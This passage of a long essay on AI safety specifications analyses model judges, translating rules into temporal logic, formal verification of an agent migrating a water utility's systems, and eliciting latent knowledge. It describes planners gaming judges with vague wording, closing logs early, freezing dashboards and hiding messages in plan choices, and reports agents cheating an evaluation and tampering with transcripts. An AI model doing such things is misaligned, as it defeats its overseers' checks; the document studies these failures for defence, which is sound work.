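Model judges do better when the question is narrow and the answer is visible. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, reports that its judge made no errors on whether the agent had tapped or swiped something, but erred 13 to 16 per cent of the time on questions such as whether a summary was correct. *ShellBench* (2026) breaks everyday tasks into short true-or-false statements. Its judge matched the human consensus on 89.9 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.75. But on safety criteria, the human annotators confirmed only 10 of the judge's 17 "fail" verdicts, compared with 81 of its 84 passes.

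On some written rubrics, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between the model judge and human raters and 0.76 between human raters. However, the task was to label chatbot replies, and each rater had to look for only one named violation. Scores can depend on the choice of judge even when the policy is detailed. *SpecEval* (2025) scored models against behaviour specifications published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two judges' scores for the same model and specification could differ by more than 0.09.

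#### Rewording the rules

An example from He and colleagues shows how unstable a rule written in ordinary language can be. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and the model locked them in the lift for their safety. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same rule, because keeping them there now risked more harm than good.

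The researchers tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One revises an ambiguous rule until a panel of model interpreters disagrees less about it. The other specifies which method of interpretation the panel should use, as legal canons do for judges. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, however, as when Im's judge repeated its mistakes.

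Instructions for interpreting a rule also need interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Hart's observation that such instructions are themselves rules written in general terms. The paper proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions about varied example cases. For instance, the utility might record that a stop does not count as a halt if it leaves the pumps without a controller. A later judge would still have to decide which recorded case a new step resembles.

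### Errors in translating English into logic

A utility that doesn't want to rely on repeated judgement could have a model translate each rule into logic once and then check every step mechanically. Language models are now the most common tool for this translation, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models given a few examples translated most of its test requirements perfectly or nearly perfectly, but for one requirement they often wrote an "if-then" backwards.

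In the migration, this error could turn a safeguard into a hazard. The rule "delete the old database only if a trial restoration has succeeded" should become

delete → restored

which forbids deletion without a successful trial. The reversed formula, restored → delete, allows the agent to delete the database without any trial and requires it to delete the database once a trial succeeds. Both formulas are well formed, so software that checks only the syntax would accept either.

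Claims about what overseers can do are harder to translate. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, built a set of 1,100 English sentences with expert translations into alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), where the angle brackets name the team that has the strategy. Some sentences have two correct translations. With F for "eventually", "the overseers can stop the agent" could mean either of these:

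- ⟨⟨Engineer⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨Operator⟩⟩F stopped
- ⟨⟨Engineer, Operator⟩⟩F stopped

If the engineer and the site operator each know half of a stop code, the second formula is true and the first is false. A utility that verified only the second might wrongly assume that the engineer could stop the agent alone.

GPT-5.4, the best model given only examples, translated 86 per cent of the test sentences correctly. A much smaller model trained on the task did about as well. On the 31 test sentences with two readings, their scores fell to 68 and 63 per cent, usually because they gave only one reading or merged the two.

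Aruta and colleagues also checked six model judges against expert labels for 598 translations, chosen to include many that the judges disputed. GPT-5.4 was the best translator, but as a judge it agreed with the experts only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the older Llama-3.3-70B. The stricter judges often rejected a translation for renaming a term, for example from "discharged" to "patient_discharged". The two experts agreed on 99.5 per cent of the translations, so people evidently find it much easier to decide whether a formula matches a sentence than whether an agent has complied with a policy.

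A perfect translation can still leave the main terms undefined. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that earlier tests, on which systems scored almost perfectly, measured only logical structure and not whether a system could connect the basic terms to the right things in a new setting. Both formulas above contain the term "stopped", but neither specifies whether a second copy of the agent must stop too.

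### Planners that select for the judge's approval

All these error rates were measured on actions or translations that nobody had chosen for their effect on the judge. A planner that drafts many plans and submits one that passes has more chances to get an unsafe plan past the judge. A comment on davidad's draft argues more generally that anything able to find a passing plan puts adversarial pressure on the specification.

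Repeated attempts let more unsafe plans through even without selection, as they did with the gate that Wan and colleagues describe. Choosing among the approved plans can increase the risk further. Suppose 2 per cent of drafts contain a harmful shortcut that the judge overlooks and that makes a plan faster than the rest. A planner that writes 100 independent drafts and submits the fastest approved one will include the shortcut about 87 per cent of the time.

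If the judge errs at random, asking it again will probably catch the shortcut on the second or third reading, but a judge that gives the same verdict 98 per cent of the time will nearly always miss it again. Im's figures also show how little a lenient judge filters out. By the benchmark's scoring, 46.6 per cent of all episodes were failures, compared with 45 per cent of those the judge approved. A very strict judge forces planners to rewrite even good plans until one passes, which may select for persuasive wording.

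A vague predicate gives the planner a reliable way to pass the judge's check. If the judge would reject a single 63 per cent cut to the trained staff but approve 200 successive cuts of 0.5 per cent, a search for approved plans will favour the small cuts. The planner may also write the description that the judge reads. "Retire unused manual procedures" and "remove the staff's ability to run the pumps without the agent" could describe the same step. Neither method requires tampering with sensors, since every fact the judge receives can be accurate.

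A plan can pass more easily if the judge interprets ambiguous terms separately at each step. At step 3 of the migration, "overseers" might include the site operator, so the engineer's faulty credential doesn't matter. At step 4, "halt" might mean only that the agent stops sending commands, so the pumps don't matter. Each step is acceptable under some reading, but the whole plan may not be acceptable under any single reading. The utility can prevent this by fixing one reading of every term before the planner starts and applying it to all six steps.

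## Predicates written in a formal language

If the utility fixes one reading of every term and writes it so that a program can apply it without a judge, it has a formal specification. The terms refer to parts of a world model, and a proof shows that no run of the model violates the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, a verifier can relate an AI system's outputs only to its inputs, not to the consequences of those outputs. A verifier can check "the agent never issues a delete command before a trial restoration" without a world model, but needs one to check "no customer loses water".

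### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if somebody implemented it successfully. The two sentences could take these forms:

| Level | Kind of specification | "Overseers can still halt the system" | "No irreversible harm so far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Absent | Absent |
| 1 | A pool of people judges the system | Staff watch a stop drill and vote | Staff review the results of each step |
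| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A language model reads the sentence and the logs | A language model reads the sentence and the logs |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The engineer's command cuts power to the listed servers within a minute | No delete command runs unless a restored copy matches the original |
| 4 | Logic that contains learned neural components | A network decides what counts as "safely halted", inside a formula about the engineer's options | A network decides what counts as "harmed", and logic keeps the flag |
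| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts definitions of "copy" and "in control", and engineers check each one | AI drafts definitions of lost data, lost money and injury, and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | All six parameters, defined for every overseer and circumstance | A causal definition of harm, with a default for everyone affected |
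| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Unnecessary, because the specification already settles when a halt matters | Unnecessary, for the same reason |

The ranking describes the benefit of success, so the utility shouldn't simply aim for the highest level. A correct formula at level 3 protects more than a faulty one at level 6. Level 3 is also a natural starting point for the halting sentence. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware with a remote kill switch and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials among the tasks that need no complex specification. For the harm sentence, the utility can forbid only particular harms at this level, such as the loss of the last copy of a database, and somebody has to think of each one.

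A formal specification can express things that a reward function typically cannot, including claims about what would have happened otherwise. Both sentences need such claims, because one is about stop commands that people may never send and the other compares people's welfare with a default. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification be possible to satisfy completely, so that the AI system gains nothing by doing more than it requires. For example, a specification should ask for "at least two tested ways to stop the agent" rather than "as many ways as possible".

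### Proofs with a learned predicate

Level 4 is attractive for terms that people recognise more easily than they define. "Safely halted" is one, since it depends on the pumps, the alarms and who is on duty. The utility could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers label recordings of the control system as "safely halted" or "not safely halted".
2. They train a network N that turns a description of a state into a score between 0 and 1, and then freeze it.
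3. They write a formula around it: whenever the engineer sends the stop command, N's score exceeds 0.9 within sixty seconds.
4. A verifier proves that every run of the world model satisfies the formula.

The verifier treats N as a fixed function from numbers to numbers. It might show, for instance, that the score exceeds 0.9 in every state where the agent's processes have ended and one controller is running. The result is a theorem about N's score. To reach a conclusion about halting, the utility needs a further premise:

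N(s) > 0.9 → the system has safely halted in s

The proof assumes this premise, and the only evidence for it is how well N matches people's labels. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are more than a million possible states, and 10,000 labelled recordings cover less than 1 per cent of them. The theorem applies to every state the model can reach, including any on which nobody has tested N.

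The labels may also fail to determine what the term means. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data cannot identify a person's reward function uniquely, even with unlimited data. A learned predicate can have the same problem. If a green lamp came on in every recording of a safe halt, a network that detects the lamp would fit the labels as well as one that detects safe halts. If the new data centre connects the lamp to a different sensor, the lamp detector may report a safe halt while the agent is still running. More recordings from the old site would not reveal the difference.

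The logic is still useful. The same network evaluates "halt" at all six steps, so a planner cannot benefit from a reading that changes between steps. The deadline and the words "whenever the engineer sends the stop command" do not depend on training data. The uncertainty about meaning is confined to one component, which people can test separately.

### Four ways to satisfy a formula and lose what matters

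A formula can be true, and the proof of it correct, while the utility loses the thing it wanted to protect.

The fire service reads hydrant pressures from the old database over an undocumented connection. The formula requires every listed user of the data to have access after every step. Step 6 cuts off the fire service, but the formula stays true because the model has no variable for that connection.

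**The model omits a side effect.** Here the model includes both the administrators' accounts and whether the backup is readable, but has no link between them. The backup software actually encrypts each copy with a key that belongs to an old administrator's account, and step 3 deletes the key along with the account. Step 6 then deletes the last readable copy, but it counts as safe because the backup is still readable in the model.

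**A planner optimises a proxy.** The utility cannot directly observe when the agent stops, so it measures the time from the stop command to the last entry in the agent's activity log. In ordinary drills, the last entry falls within a second of the actual stop. The formula requires the last entry to come within a minute of the command. A planner whose agent needs ten minutes to finish its current job can satisfy this by closing the log first and finishing the job afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. Because the limit is fixed, the planner has no reason to end the log any sooner than the limit requires, but it still has a reason to close the log early whenever the agent would take more than a minute to stop.

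**The formula is true in every state.** Suppose the utility writes "whenever the stop channel delivers a command, the agent stops within a minute", and the agent obeys every command it receives. The formula is then true even when the engineer's credential fails, because the channel delivers no command. Nayebi's first off-switch predicate was also true in every state, but for a different reason.

Different tests catch these faults. Before the migration starts, a program can catch a formula that is always true by searching for a state that violates it, or by adding a broken stop channel to the model and checking whether the formula becomes false. A full rehearsal would expose the lost encryption key if staff tried to restore the backup after step 3. Drills with the old software would not reveal the problem with the activity log, because the trick appears only when a planner has a reason to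 look for it. The utility may learn about the fire service's connection only when somebody phones to complain.

### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. Ammann (2025) quotes and answers his arguments in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson objects mainly that proofs are about systems of symbols, while harm happens in the world. Engineers verified software for the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this guaranteed only that the program would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed or even that the program would keep running if a transistor failed. He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. If nobody can prove that a drone will never hurt anyone, he sees even less hope of a proof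 against losing control of advanced AI. Prediction also requires data about initial conditions, and he thinks nobody can collect enough.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that a model can be imprecise and still support a valid guarantee if it errs in one direction. Let R(s) be the set of states that can really follow state s, and M(s) the set of states that the model allows to follow it. The model is a sound over-approximation if

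R(s) ⊆ M(s) for every state s

Suppose every step the model allows from a state in I ends in I. The model allows every real step, so every real step from I also ends in I. If the real starting state is in I too, then I is an inductive invariant of the world as well as of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues state a more general version, in which the model's states are coarser descriptions of the real ones and the steps have probabilities.

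Take the water tank that supplies customers while the pumps are off. Suppose that step 4 stops the pumps for at most four minutes and that the tank must stay at least 30 per cent full. The model assumes only that the tank starts between 60 and 80 per cent full and that customers draw between 2 and 5 per cent of its capacity each minute. After four minutes the level is between

60 − (4 × 5) = 40 per cent and 80 − (4 × 2) = 72 per cent

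so the step passes. The proof didn't need an exact starting level or an exact figure for demand, which answers the objection about initial conditions, at least for a tank.

However, cautious assumptions can make the checker refuse steps that would usually be safe. If the utility must allow for both a starting level of 50 per cent and a demand of 10 per cent a minute, the lower limit falls to 10 per cent. The checker must then refuse step 4, even though the tank would have been fine on an ordinary day. In a less predictable setting, a model broad enough to be sound may allow so many possibilities that no useful formula can be proved.

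Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 framework, argues this point in the discussion below Ammann's post. He calls the claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". He also says that run-time monitoring, which Ammann recommends as an extra defence, would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The second criticism is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and monitoring can provide evidence about whether it is.

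#### How much people can do in the model

Whether useful over-approximations exist depends on what is being modelled. Physical limits bound how fast a tank can empty, but human behaviour is much harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set. If the site operator's set includes everything physically possible, it includes unplugging the network cable just as the engineer sends the stop command. The engineer then cannot force a halt, so the halting predicate is false from the start. Excluding that behaviour makes the predicate provable again, but the proof then assumes that the operator will not unplug the cable.

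Ammann largely accepts this limit. The approach suits domains with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as the control of electrical grids, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. In the migration, it therefore suits the pumps and the tank, but not the customers who read the email in step 5.

#### Safety by region and context

Ammann also argues that a specification need not capture safety as a whole. Engineers can mark the parts of the state space that a system may enter in a given context, and specify its task separately. Verification then becomes a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. In step 4, the goal is for the new servers to control the pumps, and the forbidden region contains every state where the tank is below 30 per cent. Engineers could instead define the permitted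 region as the set of states from which a backup controller can recover.

This keeps each formula short, but to get a guarantee for the whole plan, the checker must also verify that every state in which one step can end is a permitted starting state for the next. For example, someone who writes the region for step 3 might leave out the engineer's login, because nobody expects to stop the agent during a change of credentials. Step 4 could then start with the engineer locked out.

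Ammann applies the same reasoning to one of Dickson's hardest cases, a DNA synthesis machine. Dickson claims that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that a checker could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This over-approximation would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check would not cover a sequence that encodes a toxin, because it only tests for viral entry.

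Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, describes a different solution in the same discussion. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make any others. The utility could also restrict the agent to a list of approved commands. Such a proof is much easier because it doesn't require predicting consequences, but the board or the utility must then judge which sequences or commands are harmful.

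#### Hidden effects in an approved plan

A plan that satisfies every formula might still carry a hidden message or effect in details that no formula constrains. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The utility's plan is unlikely to be unique. If 1,024 versions satisfy the specification, the choice among them can convey ten bits. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can convey.

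### When over-approximation has nothing to widen

Suppose the real state is a pair (s, h), where the model describes s and omits h. The model can still be sound if it allows every change in s that could occur under any value of h. For example, the second copy of the agent might send its own commands to the valves. A model in which any valve may move at full speed at any moment covers both these commands and a burst pipe that jolts a valve, although neither cause appears in it. The engineers can justify this range because a valve's motor has a maximum speed, whoever controls it.

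Other variables have no such physical limit. A stray program with the right permissions can overwrite a whole database in one step. In a model that allows for this, the backup can become corrupt at any moment, so no formula that requires an intact backup can be guaranteed to hold. A model that excludes this possibility might be correct, but the utility would need some reason to believe that no stray program has those permissions.

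Over-approximation cannot help at all if h is the thing that matters. The fire service's access to hydrant pressures is not a variable with too narrow a range, because the model has no such variable. Even if M(s) contained every state the model can describe, no formula in the model's vocabulary would mention the fire service. The theorem would remain true and the fire service would still lose its data. (A learned model that drops a variable has the same problem.)

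Ammann's proposed monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative controller when they disagree. It could detect the second copy if a valve moved in a way the model did not allow. But the margins that make the proof sound also make the monitor less sensitive, because fewer observations contradict a wider model. The monitor cannot detect the lost connection, because every variable it watches behaves as predicted.

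Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general replies to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is true of assumptions such as the maximum demand for water, which an auditor can read and dispute, but the assumption that nothing outside the model matters is not written in the model.

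Their other reply is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible if an AI system is dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument is not enough, because a system pursuing one outcome has to predict only the route it intends to take, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The system's knowledge may also be in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

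The strictest option in their scheme has no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world, so no variable can be missing. The utility could use it to prove that the agent's software never issues a delete command without the engineer's signature, provided the hardware works, but not that the pumps keep running, because they stop in some possible worlds.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

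If nobody can write down everything people care about, a shorter list might still be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. davidad put this forward in 2022 as the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). It states that there is a set of features of finite trajectories in the world model, each with a value of at most zero, that meets three conditions:

- People can understand the features.
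- We can be reasonably confident that if all of them are near zero, existential safety is highly probable.
- It is feasible, with high probability and with scientifically accessible technology, to bring all of them to zero.

Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity survives and keeps its long-term prospects. Dalrymple compares it to hearing safety, where a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage anyone's ears if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

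Both of the utility's sentences fit this form, although they concern a much smaller disaster. One feature could be minus the number of minutes the engineer could not stop the agent, and another minus the total irreversible harm. If the engineer is locked out for three minutes during step 3, the first feature is −3, and somebody has to decide whether that is near zero. Because the features are defined over whole trajectories, "so far" needs no added flag. Because their maximum is zero, the specification can also be satisfied completely, as the 2024 framework requires.

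The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. A rule that forbids the AI system from doing anything is easy to satisfy, but it gives no protection against other dangerous systems. Requiring the system to prevent all catastrophes would be sufficient, but perhaps impossible to satisfy.

#### Boundaries between agents

Dalrymple hoped to find the features in the boundaries between agents, which Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had been trying to formalise. He looked for a property Q of trajectories such that everything people would endorse on full reflection implies Q, and Q implies that the AI system does not kill everyone.

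The proposed mathematical tool is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the values of the blanket's variables, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

For a person, the blanket is roughly the skin and the senses. Violence and infection breach this boundary, while a cancer develops inside it. A system that only protects boundaries would therefore try to prevent murders and pandemics but not to cure cancer. Dalrymple accepted this limit because the aim was survival, not everything people value.

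He also sketched a score for an AI "night watchman" that would protect these boundaries. The score is the minimum, over all citizens, of how far anyone has violated their boundaries and how far they fall short of a baseline of natural resources, with zero as the best value. This works as an invariant if the score must stay at zero. Maximising the score doesn't protect everyone, because if one customer has already gone without water for a day, depriving a thousand more for a day leaves the minimum unchanged.

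#### Whether a finite list can suffice

Critics object that no finite list of rules can ensure existential safety, because right conduct depends on circumstances that no list covers. For example, a surgeon does good by cutting through a patient's boundary. This shows that the rule against crossing boundaries forbids some good acts, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis that obeying the list is enough for survival. An exception for consent would allow surgery, though the specification would then have to define consent and distinguish it from agreement obtained by deception.

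Another example does count against the claim of sufficiency. An AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, even though the system has not crossed anyone's skin or attacked anyone. The utility faces a small version of this problem when staff gradually forget how to run the pumps by hand.

Defenders can answer that the system committed a violation by breaking a promise people had built their plans on. The features must then cover promises and reasonable reliance as well as physical boundaries, which brings the list much closer to the comprehensive specification it was meant to avoid. A short time limit is a more modest defence. Dalrymple was optimistic about features that would ensure safety for a few weeks. A workforce doesn't usually lose its skills that fast, but the limit doesn't help if the utility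 keeps renewing it.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme specifies

The £59 million research programme that grew out of these ideas now has a narrower purpose. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, as of September 2026 it aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems. In a cyber-physical system, software controls or guides physical equipment, as at the water utility. Sound over-approximation remains an explicit goal of the programme's theoretical work, which is developing languages for world models and specifications.

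The programme's second thesis makes cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple had told ARIA in November 2025 that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would protect power and water systems, where many connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026 offered £20 million for such work. ARIA argues that AI can reduce the effort of finding proofs, the most laborious part of verification. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. The models were given the specifications, so the results do not show whether AI can write the right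 ones.

The call also makes the world easier to specify by covering only "pure cyber" attacks, which send bits through wires to make code misbehave. It excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. It therefore plans to have an independent red team spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break each verified system.

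So far, ARIA has published a set of example specifications in English for these targets. The one closest to the migration concerns WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between computers. A "control plane" would decide which devices may find and reach each other. The proposed invariant is that only authenticated and authorised devices can learn about and reach the relevant computers and resources. Registering a device, changing its keys and revoking its access must all preserve this invariant, so it has the form of an inductive invariant.

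Step 3 of the migration is a change of keys. If it accidentally locks out the on-call engineer, the invariant still holds, because no unauthorised device has gained access. In symbols, for a device d and a resource r, the invariant is

reach(d, r) → authorised(d, r)

For the stop channel, the halting sentence needs the reverse:

authorised(d, r) → reach(d, r)

ARIA's description of the software requires the configuration to be exactly what the authorised connections need, so a finished specification could include both directions. The proof would still assume that whoever issued the engineer's identity did so correctly.

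ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. It scheduled the first projects to start on 1 September 2026 and, according to its programme page, will announce the successful teams in the coming months.

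## Evidence that the plan can change

Even a perfectly written specification can depend on readings from equipment that the plan affects. Suppose a dashboard at the water utility shows a green light while a controller is running the pumps and a red light otherwise. Over the past year it wrongly stayed green during 1 per cent of interruptions, because of loose wires and late messages. These are ordinary sensor errors, and their frequency does not depend on which migration plan the utility chooses.

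Suppose one draft of the plan moves the dashboard's software to the new data centre before it moves control of the pumps. During the move, the screen keeps displaying its last reading, which was green. The light would then stay green through any interruption, so last year's 1 per cent does not apply. The order of the two steps is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

A plan can change the evidence if Pr(green | interruption), the probability that the screen shows green during an interruption, differs between plans. Kaelbling and colleagues' model allows for this because the probability of an observation depends on the action as well as the state. An error rate measured for old actions therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for new ones. Taking more readings doesn't help if the screen is frozen, because it shows the same colour every time.

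Other instruments may help. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) formally distinguishes a corrupted reading from a change in the underlying process. Corrupting a reading changes only the displayed value, while a change in the process can affect everything downstream. If the pumps stop while the screen is frozen, the water pressure still falls, and a gauge in the street could show the drop unless the plan affects that gauge too.

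AI agents have also deliberately interfered with evidence. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. According to *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a report by Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

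### How selection changes the mix

Suppose a planner writes 10,000 drafts of the migration, predicts what the dashboard would show during each, and keeps those in which the light stays green. To isolate the effect of selection, assume the dashboard is always right unless the draft interferes with it.

| | Green throughout | Red at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps always have a controller | 2,000 | 0 |
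| Pumps lose their controller | 20 | 7,980 |

Selection works well here. Only a fifth of all drafts are safe, but 99 per cent of the green ones are.

Then the old data centre's closing date moves earlier, so the old and new systems can no longer run side by side. Far fewer drafts are now safe, but freezing the dashboard is as easy as before.

| | Green throughout | Red at some point |
|---|---|---|
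| Pumps always have a controller | 10 | 0 |
| Pumps lose their controller | 20 | 9,970 |

Two thirds of the green drafts are now unsafe. The dashboard has not become less accurate, since it stays green for 0.20 per cent of unsafe drafts, compared with 0.25 per cent before. If a is the share of drafts that are safe and b the share that are unsafe but keep the light green, the unsafe share of the selected drafts is

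b ÷ (a + b)

Writing ten times as many drafts leaves this share unchanged. A planner that learns from its successes can increase it, because a green light counts as a success in both rows. If learning makes safe drafts twice as common and dashboard-freezing drafts ten times as common, 20 green drafts are safe and 200 freeze the dashboard, so 91 per cent of the green drafts are unsafe.

A second indicator helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the planner must also keep the street gauge normal, and only 2 of the 20 unsafe drafts do so. The unsafe share of passing drafts falls from two thirds to 2 in 12, or 17 per cent. But if the gauge's readings go through the same server as the dashboard, one step can freeze both, and all 20 unsafe drafts still pass.

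### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, favour using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. Sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all, and the researchers consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect something from the very AI system that guards it. Their example is an automated vault that holds a diamond under a camera. It chooses its actions in three stages:

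1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People judge samples of predicted footage, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In one, a thief might take the diamond while an altered camera keeps showing it. The search may choose that sequence because the predicted footage looks perfect. A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, argues that such a search may even be biased toward bad states that look good, because controlling the observation is easier than controlling the rest of the state. In the migration example, this would mean that b is larger than a.

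However, the predictor must have got the footage right, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not have done so without having information about the altered camera. This information is latent, meaning that it is inside the model but does not appear in its output. They call the problem of training the model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

The argument is strongest for facts that affect the footage. To predict what an altered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the alteration, but it may not need to represent where the diamond went. Similarly, a predictor trained only on the utility's dashboard could represent the frozen screen without representing anything about the pumps.

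#### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The reporter is trained on answers from people, who can answer reliably only in cases they understand. Such cases can come from a weak AI system whose attempts at tampering are obvious. Two very different reporters would do well in this training.

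A direct translator converts the predictor's description of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and outputs "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator instead takes the predicted footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
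|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind an altered camera | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training data can include correct labels for the cases in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. They differ only in cases like the one in the last row, which people label wrongly. If investigators later work out how the theft happened and correct the label, a simulator of those better-informed people will also answer "stolen". The two reporters will then differ only on thefts that the investigators would miss.

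Labelling errors favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Suppose people miss 50 thefts in 10,000 labelled cases. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator matches 9,950. With perfect labels, both would match every label, so the labels would not determine which reporter training produces.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy based on pairs of worlds with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen behind a hacked camera in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two. However, a reporter might also earn this reward by reacting to an internal difference unrelated to the diamond.

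Whether the diamond is in the vault is a clear question. In the discussion of the announcement, Cotra says that the theft may be beyond human understanding as long as people can understand the outcome. But the question "Can the overseers still halt the system?" does not meet that condition until the utility has decided who the overseers are and what counts as a halt. Until then, even an honest reporter has no definite human concept to translate into.

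### Checking against the whole world model

davidad considered a world model that people can understand much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from an AI system trained end to end. A footnote to his 2022 draft says that checking a plan against the entire formal world model already rules out tampering with physical sensors.

This works when the model includes the route by which the plan can change the evidence. Suppose the utility's model includes the pumps, the dashboard and the server that connects them, and the specification requires the pumps to have a controller but does not mention the dashboard light. The checker can then derive that moving the server first would hide an interruption in control, and it rejects any draft plan that causes such an interruption, whatever colour the light would show.

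According to the footnote, the central planner gets all its information from the same model. This gives some protection even against routes the model omits. If the model omits the link between the server and the dashboard, it predicts the same result whether or not a draft breaks that link. The search therefore does not directly favor drafts that break it, though such a draft can still pass by chance.

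That protection depends on the planner having no relevant information beyond what is in the engineers' model. A language model may have learned from the monitoring software's manual that the screen freezes during a move, even if the engineers left this out. If its training also rewarded green lights, it has an incentive to use that information. The checker can't flag the draft, because nothing in the engineers' model distinguishes it from a harmless one.

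davidad's design uses a range of models to reduce this danger. A comment below the draft describes the hope that, whatever an unsafe AI system wants to hide, at least one model in the range will reveal it, so that the plan fails the worst-case test. For example, the range could include models in which the screen freezes and models in which it does not. It provides no protection if every model in it lacks a variable for the effect.

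Once the plan is under way, a checker that reviews the migration before each step also depends on sensors, because it has to start from the current state and gets that state from readings. If step 2 froze a display in a way the model doesn't include, the proof for step 4 may start from a false premise. davidad proposed combining a large ensemble of state estimators, partly to make it harder for them to collude. This protects against a few bad estimators but not against a frozen display that all of them read.

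### Predicates on the planner's beliefs

The utility could instead require that the planner not believe the invariant will fail, which uses the planner's own knowledge as a safeguard. A planner that predicts a green light because it expects the screen to freeze may also expect the interruption that the frozen screen would hide. The requirement covers routes to failure that the engineers left out, provided the planner knows about them and their consequences. It does not cover failures the planner doesn't expect, such as one caused by a corrupt backup that it takes to be sound.

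If the requirement is only that the planner not believe the pumps will lose their controller, a planner that has never considered the pumps meets it. A stronger version requires the planner to assign a probability of at least 0.99 to the invariant holding throughout the plan. A planner that has assigned no probability fails this version, but an overconfident one can still pass.

Someone also has to read the planner's belief reliably. Asking the planner brings back the problem of the two reporters, and a tool that inspects its internals also makes errors. Of the 30 green drafts from the harder migration, 20 are unsafe. If the planner expects the failure in all 20, and the tool detects this nine times in ten and never rejects a safe draft, then 12 drafts pass and two of them, or 17 per cent, are unsafe.

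Like the figures for the gate and the model judges, this one holds only if rejected drafts stay rejected. If the planner keeps rewording the unsafe drafts until they all pass, the unsafe share returns to two thirds.

### Reading beliefs from inside a model

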